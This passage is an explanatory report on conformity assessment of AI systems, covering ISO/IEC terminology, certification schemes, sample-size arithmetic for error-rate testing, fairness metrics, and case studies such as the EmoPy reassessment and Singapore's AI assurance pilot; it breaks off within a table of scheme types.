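# Conformity assessment of AI: products, processes, services, organisations and persons

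## What conformity assessment is and what can be assessed

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that something meets stated requirements. Examples include a laboratory checking a toy for lead, an inspector examining a lift and an examiner certifying a welder. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out a shared vocabulary for it in their joint ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards. Trade is a major reason for having a shared vocabulary. Kuch and Kirmes of the German accreditation body DAkkS explain in *AI Certification* that countries in the World Trade Organization can accept each other's assessments when the assessment bodies work in a comparable way, so companies avoid paying for the same assessment twice.

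Conformity assessment developed around manufactured goods. AI systems fit into it less easily because they consist of software, data and the people who build and use them.

An employer might use an AI system to screen job applications. A software firm, the supplier, trains the system on past applications and rents it to employers as an online service. The system scores each application against the job description and returns a ranked list, which a recruiter at the employer reviews before deciding whom to interview. Employers, applicants and regulators all have reason to ask whether the system is accurate and fair, but none of them can tell from the ranked list.

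### Requirements, schemes and attestation

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", for example in a law, a standard or a contract. An assessor who shows that a product fails its requirements has still carried out a conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 17000 does not define "conformity" on its own or deal with compliance, so a product may pass an assessment against a standard and still break a law that the standard does not cover.

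Requirements can be general or detailed. "The system treats applicants fairly" is a general requirement for the screening system. A detailed one would set a number, such as a maximum gap of two percentage points between the rates at which equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist. ISO/IEC's draft guidelines on assessment schemes (ISO/IEC DIS 17067, 2025) recommend stating requirements as outcomes, with limits and tolerances, so that different assessors apply them in the same way. Such limits are often missing for AI. Kuch and Kirmes point out that experts have not yet agreed on how to measure bias in a dataset, how much of it is acceptable, or what threshold a model must exceed to count as robust.

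A scheme is the set of rules that describes the object of an assessment, identifies the requirements and sets out the method. The object is whatever the requirements apply to. Every conformity assessment has a scheme, even if nobody wrote it down, and a purchase contract can serve as one. Scheme owners face a trade-off that ISO/IEC describes in the same draft. Loose rules suit many products but leave the choice of activities to the assessor, so two certificates from the same scheme may be based on quite different work. Very detailed rules make results consistent, but they narrow the scheme's scope and slow its improvement. These drawbacks are serious for AI because test methods change from year to year.

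Attestation means issuing a statement, following a decision, that the demonstration has succeeded. The statement can be a certificate, a mark on a product, a letter or an entry in a database. It conveys assurance but does not by itself give the reader any contractual or legal guarantee.

### Who carries out the assessment

The first party is the person or organisation that provides the object being assessed, or is itself that object. The second party has an interest in the object as a user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. For the screening system, the supplier's own test team is a first party, an employer that tests the system before buying it is a second party, and an independent certification body is a third party. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a consultant whom the supplier hires and controls is still a first party, even if the consultant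 works for another firm, so an assessment that a supplier calls "external" may not be independent.

The names for attestations follow from the parties:

- A *declaration* is a first-party attestation.
- *Certification* is a third-party attestation about any object except an assessment body.
- *Accreditation* is a third-party attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent.

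Second-party attestation has no special name. When an employer approves the screening system for use in its own offices, that approval is neither a declaration nor a certification.

The definition of certification requires a third party but does not mention accreditation, so it is wider than Kuch and Kirmes's statement that only an accredited body may certify. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft of guidance for AI, also lists peer assessment and even self-declaration as ways for a certification body to show its competence. A buyer who sees the word "certified" therefore has to find out who checked the certification body.

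### From selection to surveillance

Every assessment follows the same sequence, whatever the object. The first step is selection, in which the assessor plans the work and draws samples. For the screening system, this means fixing the software version, the types of vacancy and the set of test applications. In the next step, determination, the assessor gathers facts by testing, inspection, audit or some other activity. Someone then reviews whether that work was suitable and sufficient, for example whether the sample contained enough older applicants and whether the laboratory tested the version that employers use. Based on the review, a person or body decides whether the object has met the requirements. ISO/IEC regards this decision as the defining activity of conformity assessment. Attestation then makes a positive decision known.

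The difference between determination and attestation matters a great deal for AI. An attestation can cover the whole object, even though a test result holds only for the items tested. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 applications through the screening system and finds the error rate within the limit. The certificate will also cover how the system handles applications that nobody has written yet. A sample of bolts from one production line usually represents the rest well, but the inference is weaker for job applications, because next year's vacancies may come from another trade or attract people with unfamiliar careers. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the sample still resembles the applications the system will receive.

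Some schemes stop at determination. A laboratory may then report its measurements and leave the conclusion to the client, with no attestation at all.

Surveillance is the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep an attestation valid. It suits objects that can change significantly over time and services provided continuously, and an online screening service fits both descriptions. A scheme can instead give the certificate an expiry date and require a new assessment after that date. Either way, the scheme owner should specify how much the object may change before it needs reassessment, which is awkward for software updated every few weeks.

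### Objects and the tools that fit them

Under ISO/IEC 17000, conformity assessment can apply to products, processes, services, systems, installations, projects, data, designs, materials, claims, persons and organisations, or any combination of them. Methods of assessment include testing, inspection and auditing. Testing measures characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Inspection examines the object and may also rely on professional judgement. An audit gathers evidence about how an organisation works and compares it with criteria.

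Validation and verification assess claims. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim is true. An assessor can validate the supplier's claim that its system will halve the time employers spend on nursing vacancies, and can verify its claim that the system handled two million applications last year. AI developers also use the two words for a stage of development in which they check their own model, and ISO/IEC's drafters warned that readers of its guidance for AI would confuse the two senses.

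| Tool | Standard for the assessor | Usual object, after ISO/IEC | AI objects, after Kuch and Kirmes | Typical surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Material, product, equipment or system | Dataset, model, user-facing software, hardware | No |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Equipment, facility, product, process or service | Dataset, model, user-facing software, hardware | Depends on the scheme |
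| Validation and verification | ISO/IEC 17029 | Claim | Model (validation only) | No |
| Product, process or service certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | Product, process or service | Complete AI system | Depends on the scheme |
| Management-system certification | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management system | Organisation that provides or uses AI | Yes |
| Certification of persons | ISO/IEC 17024 | A person's competence | Outside the mapping | Depends on the scheme |

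The standards in the second column apply to the assessor, not the AI system. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations also known as CEN/CLC/TR 17894, sorts standards into five levels. One level covers the requirements that a product or organisation has to meet. Others cover the bodies that assess it, and the last contains ISO/IEC 17011, which sets rules for the accreditation bodies that check those assessors. For example, to have its AI management system (its policies, roles and procedures for AI) certified, the supplier of the screening system has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, while the certification body has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. Similarly, it is a mistake to call an AI product "certified to ISO/IEC 17065", because that standard applies to the body that certifies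 the product.

Kuch and Kirmes leave out the certification of persons because they are concerned with market access, where the AI system counts as a product. They argue that the existing tools are general enough for AI and that the 17000 series needs no new standard. The gaps are at a lower level, in schemes written for AI and in agreed test methods. They think assessors can directly examine systems whose rules an expert can read, such as knowledge-based systems, with some confidence. Deep neural networks are hard to predict, so Kuch and Kirmes recommend assessing them indirectly, through the provider's management system and monitoring in use. They call certification of the AI management system "the only trust anchor available".

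That goes too far, because an assessor can feed thousands of applications to a neural network and count whom it rejects without seeing how it works inside. But the assessor has no agreed way to decide which count matters or how large a gap is tolerable, and a management-system certificate does not provide one. Their argument for continued monitoring in use is stronger, since a sample predicts the behaviour of such a network poorly.

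### Five objects in one screening system

In the running example, the software is the most obvious object of assessment. If it is certified as a product, a buyer can conclude that a particular version met specified limits on the kinds of job applications the assessor tested, but not that it would do so for other languages or trades, or for an employer that sets its own cut-off score and never looks at anyone below it.

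The screening service includes hosting, updates, support and complaint handling as well as the software. An assessor might measure how quickly the supplier corrects a faulty job profile or answers an applicant who asks for a review. ISO/IEC notes that assessors of services look at procedures and also at tangible elements, such as the cleanliness of vehicles in public transport. A good result would reassure an employer about the service's day-to-day reliability, but the software could still rank applicants badly.

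A third possible object of assessment is the development process, which covers how the supplier collects data, trains the model, tests it and approves a release. A positive result shows that the supplier follows the required steps, such as checking for bias before every release, but not that any one release is free of bias. Even so, assessors of software rely heavily on process. CEN-CENELEC reports that under the EU's former rules for medical devices, assessment bodies expected software makers to have their entire quality system assessed, because nobody can test software exhaustively. Evidence about the process and evidence about the product can also support each other. An assessor who certifies a welding process may test sample welds, and one who certifies a development process could likewise test a few of the resulting models.

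Certification of the supplier covers its management system. From it, an employer learns that the supplier has assigned responsibilities for AI, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. The certificate does not cover any particular product, so a supplier with an excellent management system may still sell a mediocre screening tool. Some commentators on the ISO/IEC guidance raised the more serious objection that the organisation sets its own objectives and carries out its own risk assessment, and both may fall short of what outsiders would accept.

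Finally, an examiner can certify the recruiter who reviews the ranked list. The certificate would show that, when examined, she could interpret the scores and recognise a doubtful one. It would not show whether her employer gives her the time and authority to overrule the system, and her competence does not help applicants whom the system ranks so low that she never reads their files.

One scheme can combine several objects as long as each has its own requirements and method. ISO/IEC gives the example of an invented scheme for boat docks. A certification body certifies the docking service for three years and checks it annually. The inspectors hold personal certificates, the certification body is accredited, and the dock operator declares every year that its quality management system meets the standard. A scheme for the screening system could take the same form.

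Opinions differ on how much weight the supplier's management system should carry in such a combination. The 2024 working draft of the ISO/IEC guidance proposed a "joint certification" of the AI system and the management system behind it. Supporters thought the combination gave the strongest grounds for trust. Others replied that many product certification schemes already include management requirements and that a new label would confuse the market. A third group wanted to certify only the AI system. ISO/IEC (2026) opened a later draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42007, for public comment until 3 November 2026, and DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

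### One model under many products

A general-purpose AI model makes it harder to identify the object of assessment. Suppose the supplier licenses a large language model instead of training its own, and a thousand other firms use the same model for tutoring, legal research and customer service. An assessor could treat the model, the component that scores applications, or the complete screening system as the object.

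An object of conformity assessment needs requirements that apply to it, and the most important requirements here depend on how the model is used. For example, whether applicants of different ages have equal chances depends on the supplier's instructions to the model, the job description, the cut-off score and the recruiter, so the model cannot be assessed as "fair in recruitment" on its own. A single assessment, on which a thousand firms could rely, can still cover requirements that apply to the model itself, such as documentation of the training data, resistance to known attacks or accuracy on a fixed set of tasks. Kuch and Kirmes accordingly list the model as a separate object that can be inspected, validated and tested, but reserve certification for the system with all its components.

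Assessing only the complete system has drawbacks too. The supplier may have no access to the training data of a model it licenses, and each of the thousand firms would pay for largely the same tests. Under the general rules for schemes, a scheme may accept earlier results if it states the conditions. The assessor of the screening system could therefore take over the model's results on security and documentation and run new tests for everything that depends on recruitment. The model and the system would then be separate objects in one scheme. This works only while the system runs on the version of the model that the earlier assessor examined.

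The system is therefore the right object to assess against requirements about the effect on applicants, and its description has to be precise. Under the ISO/IEC working draft, the description should state the intended use, the life-cycle stages and components under assessment, the inputs and outputs, and the properties that the assessor will examine. The draft suggests that a certificate also name uses for which the system is not intended and any geographical or demographic limits. A certificate for the screening system might cover office vacancies in Germany and exclude video interviews. An ISO/IEC proposal for a separate standard on describing AI systems as objects of assessment (ISO/IEC NP 26741) reports that current descriptions differ in structure, terms and detail, which makes results hard to compare. The vote on that proposal closed in July 2026.

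### Risk assessment, impact assessment, capability evaluation and market surveillance

Several other activities produce evidence about AI systems and are easy to mistake for conformity assessment. One is risk assessment, which identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious it is, and evaluates whether the risk is acceptable. It can begin without any stated requirement, and it produces a ranking of risks rather than a verdict on conformity. When a law requires risk management, the conformity assessor examines whether the supplier manages its risks as required. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) lists the existence of a risk management system among the items to check in a conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act.

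An impact assessment examines how a system affects people and society. For the screening system, it might show that people with career gaps stop applying to employers that use it. Such a finding is useful even if no requirement covers the effect, and a system that meets every requirement of a scheme may still have such effects.

Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance how many benchmark questions it answers correctly. A score alone does not demonstrate conformity, but once a scheme sets a minimum score, the same measurement can be used in the determination step. Most AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean the measurement alone, whereas in ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification bodies, it means selection and determination together (European Union Agency for Railways, glossary entry *Evaluation*).

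In market surveillance, public authorities check products already on sale and act against those that break the law. They can order a product off the market whether or not it has a certificate. Surveillance in the ISO/IEC sense is a different activity, such as a certification body's yearly visit to a supplier to check whether the certificate it issued is still valid.

### The terms of European law

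The EU's AI Act applies much of this vocabulary through product safety law. A high-risk AI system is one that has to meet the Act's main requirements because of its use, such as screening job applications, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. A notified body is an assessment body that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments required by law. A provider uses the CE marking to indicate that its product meets the applicable EU requirements. For many products the law accepts the maker's own declaration, so the marking does not always mean that an outside body has assessed the product.

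CEN-CENELEC's review connects the two vocabularies. It looks for gaps in the methods for assessing products, services, processes, management systems and organisations, both across industries and in particular ones. It identifies ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification bodies, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. This makes the AI system the main object of assessment, although a notified body also examines the provider's quality management system. One gap the review found is that documents define key terms differently. It also found no clear answer to whether a notified body that already assesses, say, machinery or medical devices needs a second designation to assess the AI inside them. The review used the Act's text as of February 2024, before final adoption, so some article and annex numbers in the review no longer match the law.

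## Testing, inspection and validation of AI systems

An assessor needs facts about an AI system before deciding whether it meets its requirements. Testing, inspection, verification and validation provide different kinds of facts.

Testing follows a set procedure and usually produces a value. For example, a laboratory might report that an employer's screening system placed 0.7% of qualified applicants below the cut-off score. A second laboratory that follows the same procedure should get nearly the same figure, whatever its staff think of the system.

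An inspector can compare the object directly with a detailed requirement, but needs professional judgement for a general one. For example, a scheme might require training data "suitable for the intended applicants". If people over 55 sent only 2% of the applications in the data, one inspector might conclude that this is too few, while another competent inspector might accept it. Kuch and Kirmes expect certifiers of AI systems to rely on inspection and audit, and in some cases to add laboratory tests using defined or standardised metrics.

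Verification and validation both start from a claim. To verify that an AI system for screening job applications wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of qualified applicants last year, an assessor can have recruiters reread a sample of the rejected applications. If the claim is that the rate will stay below 1% when a supermarket chain starts using the system to hire warehouse staff, there are no applications to reread yet. The assessor can only validate this claim by judging whether other evidence, such as tests on warehouse applications from other employers, makes it plausible.

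### What developers mean by validation and verification

Software engineers usually use "verification" and "validation" differently from how the terms are used in conformity assessment. They verify a system by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking that it serves its intended use. Standards for AI testing follow this usage. According to ISO's summary (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 maps testing processes to the "verification and validation" stages of an AI system's life cycle.

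In machine learning, "validation" has another meaning. Developers set aside part of their data as validation data and use it to tune the model. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes how the makers of EmoPy, an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces, used validation data to refine their model. Accuracy on validation data tends to be too high, because the developers kept the settings that worked best on those cases. A "98% validation accuracy" advertised in a brochure is therefore not the result of an independent test, nor does it mean that a claim has been confirmed. An outside assessor needs cases that the developers have never used.

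Kuch and Kirmes add that a method for conformity assessment, unlike a developer's method, which only has to work for the developer's own model, has to work for many systems and give comparable results in different laboratories. Experts therefore have to validate the method itself, calibrate it where applicable and agree on it internationally.

### What a laboratory test needs

A laboratory needs a quantity it can measure. "Fairness to applicants" is too vague, but the laboratory can measure the share of qualified applicants whom the system places below the cut-off, once it has defined "qualified". It could, for instance, class applicants as qualified if three recruiters, working separately, each judge that they meet every essential criterion in the job advertisement.

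Even established metrics can be ambiguous. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure for AI-written text. It can mean that the source supports the text, or only that the source does not contradict it. If the screening system writes in a summary that an applicant "leads teams well" but the CV does not mention leadership, the summary is faithful only in the second sense.

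The laboratory also needs a threshold set before the test, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the result can make almost any system pass.

The sample has to resemble the applications the system will receive, which general benchmarks rarely do. According to *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, a post by Singapore's AI safety institute, a model that leads a public ranking may still fail once a company combines it with its own data, filters and search functions.

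A reference dataset contains cases with agreed correct answers, so that laboratories can check their methods against one another. Kuch and Kirmes suggest that standards bodies may have to develop synthetic reference datasets, and point to ISO 17034, the standard for producers of reference materials, as a model. Synthetic data avoids privacy problems but may lack the oddities of real data. Publishing a dataset lets outsiders examine it, but developers may then train their systems on it.

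Repeatability means that the same laboratory gets the same result when it repeats a test under the same conditions. A system built on a language model may give the same application a score of 71 one day and 64 the next. The laboratory can fix the software version and settings, run each application several times and report the spread of scores. Ten runs of one application show how much the system's scores vary for that application, but they cover only one applicant.

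Finally, the laboratory has to state the uncertainty of its measurements. If the system wrongly rejects 7 of 1,000 qualified applicants, the measured rate is 0.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The result therefore does not show that the true rate is below 1%.

### How many applications to test

Suppose a scheme requires the laboratory to show with 95% confidence that the system wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified applicants. Consider a system that only just fails this requirement, with a true error rate of exactly 1%. It handles each application correctly with probability 0.99, and *n* independent applications with probability 0.99ⁿ. The laboratory wants such a system to get through without an error at most 5% of the time:

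0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 applications. If it is willing to accept one error, it has to add the probability of exactly one error:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 473, for which the two terms are 0.86% and 4.12%. The 95% describes the procedure, under which a system at or above the limit passes at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a system that has passed has a 95% probability of being good.

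The laboratory has to choose its plan in advance. If it starts with 299 applications and extends the test to 473 whenever it finds one error, a system with a 1% error rate passes 7.6% of the time.

Small samples are also hard on good systems, as the following calculation shows.

| Errors allowed | Applications needed | Chance of passing at a true error rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true error rate of 0.1% |
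|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A system with half the permitted error rate would fail the cheapest test almost four times in five, so its supplier has good reason to pay for a larger test.

Specialists can get this arithmetic wrong too. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,100 prompts, but in the AI Verify Foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000. With 10,000 prompts, the probability of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

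The calculation assumes that the applications are independent. A tester might instead write 30 applications and have a language model produce ten variants of each. If the system always treats the variants of one application alike, the 300 cases provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and a test without errors shows only that the error rate is below 9.5%.

If the limit has to hold separately for men and women under and over 50, the laboratory needs 299 applications from each of the four groups, or 1,196 in total. Dividing 299 applications equally among the groups would give each about 75, and a test without errors would then support only the claim that each group's error rate is below 3.9%. If women over 50 send 5% of all applications, the laboratory would have to draw about 6,000 at random to get enough from them, so sampling each group separately requires fewer applications.

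These 1,196 applications are enough if the system has to pass in all four groups, since any group above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the laboratory reports each group as a separate finding, it needs more applications, because with four groups at the limit, the chance that at least one passes wrongly is 18%. To keep this chance below 5%, the laboratory needs 435 applications per group, or 1,740 altogether. The supplier's risk also grows. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% in every group has only a 30% chance of completing four tests of 299 applications without an error.

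A larger test sample does not correct for a mix of cases that differs from real use. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 0.2% of qualified applicants with continuous careers and 5% of those with career gaps. If people with gaps make up 10% of the test sample, the overall error rate is 0.68% and the system meets the limit. At an employer where they make up 30% of applicants, the rate is 1.64%. Testing a million applications in the original mix would only measure the 0.68% more precisely. The laboratory can reduce the problem by reporting the rate for each type of career, so employers can calculate the overall rate for their own applicants. It cannot report a rate for a type of applicant it did not sample.

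### Missing measures and new testing standards

The arithmetic works for any error a tester can count. Agreeing on what to count is harder, and Kuch and Kirmes regard the lack of agreement as a central gap. Two laboratories that measure different things under the name "bias" cannot produce comparable results.

For example, the system might shortlist 100 of 200 equally qualified men and 84 of 200 equally qualified women. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, so the system meets the four-fifths rule, a common American test under which a group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. But the two rates differ by eight percentage points, so the system fails a limit of two points. The four-fifths result is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 68% to 104%.

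Robustness results also depend on how the tester alters the inputs. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the company Resaro tested an assistant for investigating money laundering by introducing missing values, errors and faulty logic into 100 ordinary queries. A laboratory that used misspellings or a different file format instead would get a different figure for the same product.

A scheme owner can still choose a measure and a limit, and a certificate based on them has a definite meaning. The lack of agreement mainly prevents readers from comparing certificates issued under different schemes. It also lets suppliers look for the scheme whose measure best suits their product.

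Standards published or drafted in 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap in procedure. The main series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI testing. Part 2, a technical specification published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose techniques according to the system's risks. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the testing and certification company SGS, lists data quality and model testing among the series' subjects.

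Other parts are less advanced. Part 3 covers formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour), simulation and evaluation. Its first draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO, 2025), and a second reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026 (ISO, 2026). Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, an entry by the German standards body DIN, lists it as a project begun in April 2025. Part 8, on systems that answer text prompts with text, is a working-group draft, according to ISO. Singapore proposed it, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* gives its purpose as reproducible and comparable results, which is close to what Kuch and Kirmes ask for.

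Standards bodies are also making some progress on measures. *International Standards on AI*, a list by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), includes a technical specification of AI metrics within the 29119 series. BSI's draft *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) describes a statistical method for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

The published scopes of these documents cover processes, techniques and metrics, but not thresholds for acceptable bias or sufficient robustness. A general standard could hardly set such thresholds, because an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender may be intolerable in recruitment. International committees can agree on how to measure a property, but scheme owners, particular industries or legislators will have to set the thresholds.

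### The Fraunhofer catalogue in practice

Where there are no agreed tests, an assessor can work through a structured set of questions. The AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer provides one that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor describes the system and its life cycle, rates the risk in each dimension, and sets objectives and criteria for the dimensions that matter. Finally, the assessor judges the measures taken and weighs conflicts between dimensions.

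Autischer and colleagues applied the catalogue to the emotion recognition in *RIOT*, an interactive film. A webcam photographs the viewer, EmoPy classifies the face as angry, fearful, calm or surprised, and the result determines how the film continues. The researchers rated four of the six dimensions as medium risk and examined two of them, reliability and fairness. They concluded that the system could be certified for reliability if its testing and documentation improved. They rejected it on fairness because its makers had not defined fairness metrics or the groups to compare.

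The researchers describe the work as time-consuming but do not say how many hours it took. They had to collect articles, videos and code from several places, question the former lead developer and fill gaps with assumptions, including about which model the installation used. Some questions in the catalogue were nearly identical. The catalogue deals with documents and does not require the assessor to examine code. This protects trade secrets but makes the catalogue almost useless for a project that consists only of code. It also lacks guidance on how to answer the questions.

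EmoPy no longer had a development team to correct the faults, so Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt, improved and reassessed the model in a second study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In ISO/IEC terms, this "self-certification" would be a declaration, since the researchers assessed their own system.

The rebuilt original model was right in 54% of cases, but its average confidence was 27%, barely above the 25% of a random guess among four emotions. The earlier document-based assessment had missed this. The researchers then enlarged the network from about 1,700 to more than 300,000 parameters, added a third collection of images and used software to label the faces by gender, race and age. The new model reached an accuracy of 68%. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 54% was measured on validation images and the 68% on test images from the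 enlarged collection.

The researchers concluded that the new model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They had considerable freedom in reaching this verdict:

- Their minimum accuracy was 60%. The model fell short of it on blurred images, with 55%, but they accepted this because the operator can control image quality.
- Accuracy was 7.85 percentage points higher for the best-served racial group than for the worst-served one. They called the gap acceptable without deriving a limit.
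- For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.6%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers found no further training images for this group and pointed out that older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that other uses would require a solution before certification.

The researchers also treated the rise in average confidence from 27% to 78.7% as an improvement. If that figure covers all predictions, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points, because it is right only 68% of the time. An assessor who compared confidence with accuracy might have counted the rise against the model. The catalogue helped the researchers find real faults, but another assessor with the same evidence could have reached a different verdict.

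### Testing real applications in Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They brought together 17 organisations that used generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested complete applications, such as a hospital's report summariser and an airport's chatbot, rather than the underlying models. Nearly all the applications were already in use, at least by a limited group.

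Testers simulated unusual situations in ten projects and used data made for the application in nine. Seven projects included red teaming, and only five used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as offensive content. The most common difficulty was finding or producing suitable test data, which 13 projects reported. Three had trouble repeating their results.

Many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used a few hundred cases. By the arithmetic above, that is enough to show an error rate below about 1% if no errors occur, but not to show it for each of several groups or to find rare failures.

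One project closely resembled the running example. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells hiring managers a tool that scores applicants' answers to three interview questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI created artificial candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers. The firm calculated the ratios between the groups' results, which New York City's required bias audits also report, and chose 80%, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, as its own pass mark. Because the model's scores varied from run to run, the firm repeated the test and calculated how many runs it needed for a statistically significant result.

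Testing with identical answers isolates the effect of the candidate's stated sex or race, but it cannot show whether the tool gives lower scores to a way of speaking more common in one group. The quality test was also lenient, since good answers only had to score above the average and bad ones below it. Fairly AI also compared the tool's scores with those of GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, but this only measured agreement between two models, either of which could be wrong.

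The AI Verify Foundation counts 14 projects in which a language model judged the results, and 13 with human reviewers. A judge model is fast, but like any measuring instrument it makes errors. To show that fewer than 1% of applications are wrongly rejected, a laboratory needs 299 applications without a reported error, or 373 if the judge misses one in five wrongful rejections. Most testers therefore compared the judge's decisions with those of human experts. The foundation also recommends checking intermediate steps. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve compared the facts the model had extracted from medical reports with an expert's list, then used a fixed decision tree to check the recommendation.

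The foundation and IMDA did not ask for the test results, so the pilot provides evidence of how firms test applications but not of how well the applications worked. It also does not show whether two firms would reach the same verdict on the same application. Some participants named such consistency as a goal for future standards.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and runs projects of up to three months, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports 30 applications tested by May 2026, which matches the pilot's 17 plus 13 new ones. The new cases include a hiring agent from impress.ai and a job-matching function from the recruitment site Jobstreet. Results remain confidential to the participants, and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance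 Sandbox* (2025) states that they should not expect regulatory certainty.

IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). In October 2026 it added a kit for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that this kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Someone testing a hiring agent that writes to applicants and books interviews would have to examine each of these steps as well as the final shortlist.

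AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA presented the kit together with an accreditation scheme for testing firms. Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm must show that it can perform the specific tests it offers, and its accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation warns buyers that an accredited firm's test covers only the agreed risks and the system as it was when tested, and that they are still responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

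## Certification of AI products, processes and services

A certificate records an independent body's decision that something meets the requirements of a scheme, whereas a test report provides measurements that the buyer has to interpret. For AI, a certificate may cover the system itself, how its supplier develops it or how the supplier delivers it.

### How a certification body works

ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. A body has to work from a certification scheme, so it cannot certify an AI system as "trustworthy" without specified requirements. If the supplier of a system that screens job applications asks for a certificate, the body first checks that the scheme covers the system and that its own staff are competent to assess it. Its evaluators then test the system, inspect the training data or visit the supplier, as the scheme prescribes.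 People who took no part in the evaluation review the results and decide whether to certify the system. This separation makes it harder for an evaluator who has spent weeks with the supplier to approve the system without proper scrutiny, but it does not compensate for weak requirements in the scheme.

After a positive decision, the certification body issues the certificate and binds the supplier by contract to rules on how the certificate may be used. The body can later suspend the certificate, withdraw it or narrow its scope. For example, if new tests showed that a hiring tool wrongly rejected too many applicants for warehouse jobs, the body could limit the certificate to office jobs.

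### Building a scheme

Scheme owners can follow the guidelines in ISO/IEC 17067. The 2013 edition covers the certification of products, processes and services, and a new edition will cover every kind of conformity assessment scheme. The final draft entered the approval stage on 18 May 2026, according to *ISO/IEC FDIS 17067*, an entry by the Serbian standards body, ISS.

In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC advises a prospective owner to check whether an existing scheme meets the need, because a new one adds costs and may hinder trade. The owner then brings in the interested parties, which for the screening system would include employers, suppliers and applicants' representatives. Together they agree on who will own, govern and pay for the scheme before they write its detailed rules.

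The rules of a certification scheme cover much more than the object of certification, the requirements and the test methods. The scheme owner also has to classify failures and set deadlines for correcting them. A scheme for screening systems, for example, might treat an outdated user manual as a minor failure and an excessive rate of wrong rejections as a major one. The owner also decides who handles complaints, how to deal with fraudulent certificates and whether to publish a directory of certified systems.

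ISO/IEC uses the term "scheme integrity" for checks on the assessors' work. The scheme owner repeats some of their assessments and may keep the timing and method secret, so that certification bodies know any of their files could be examined. For AI, an owner could keep a private set of job applications and run it through systems that different bodies have certified. If the systems one body had certified did markedly worse than the others, the owner would have reason to examine that body. Assessors may also use AI tools, in which case the draft holds the people or organisations behind the tool responsible for the result.

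### Which scheme types suit software

ISO/IEC's draft describes seven types of certification scheme, which differ mainly in what the certification body does after issuing the certificate. The last column of the table shows how they apply to software.

| Type | First assessment | Surveillance | Possible use for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Samples of a product type | None | One fixed version |
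| 1b | A whole batch, by sampling or by testing every item | None | A batch of devices with the software installed |
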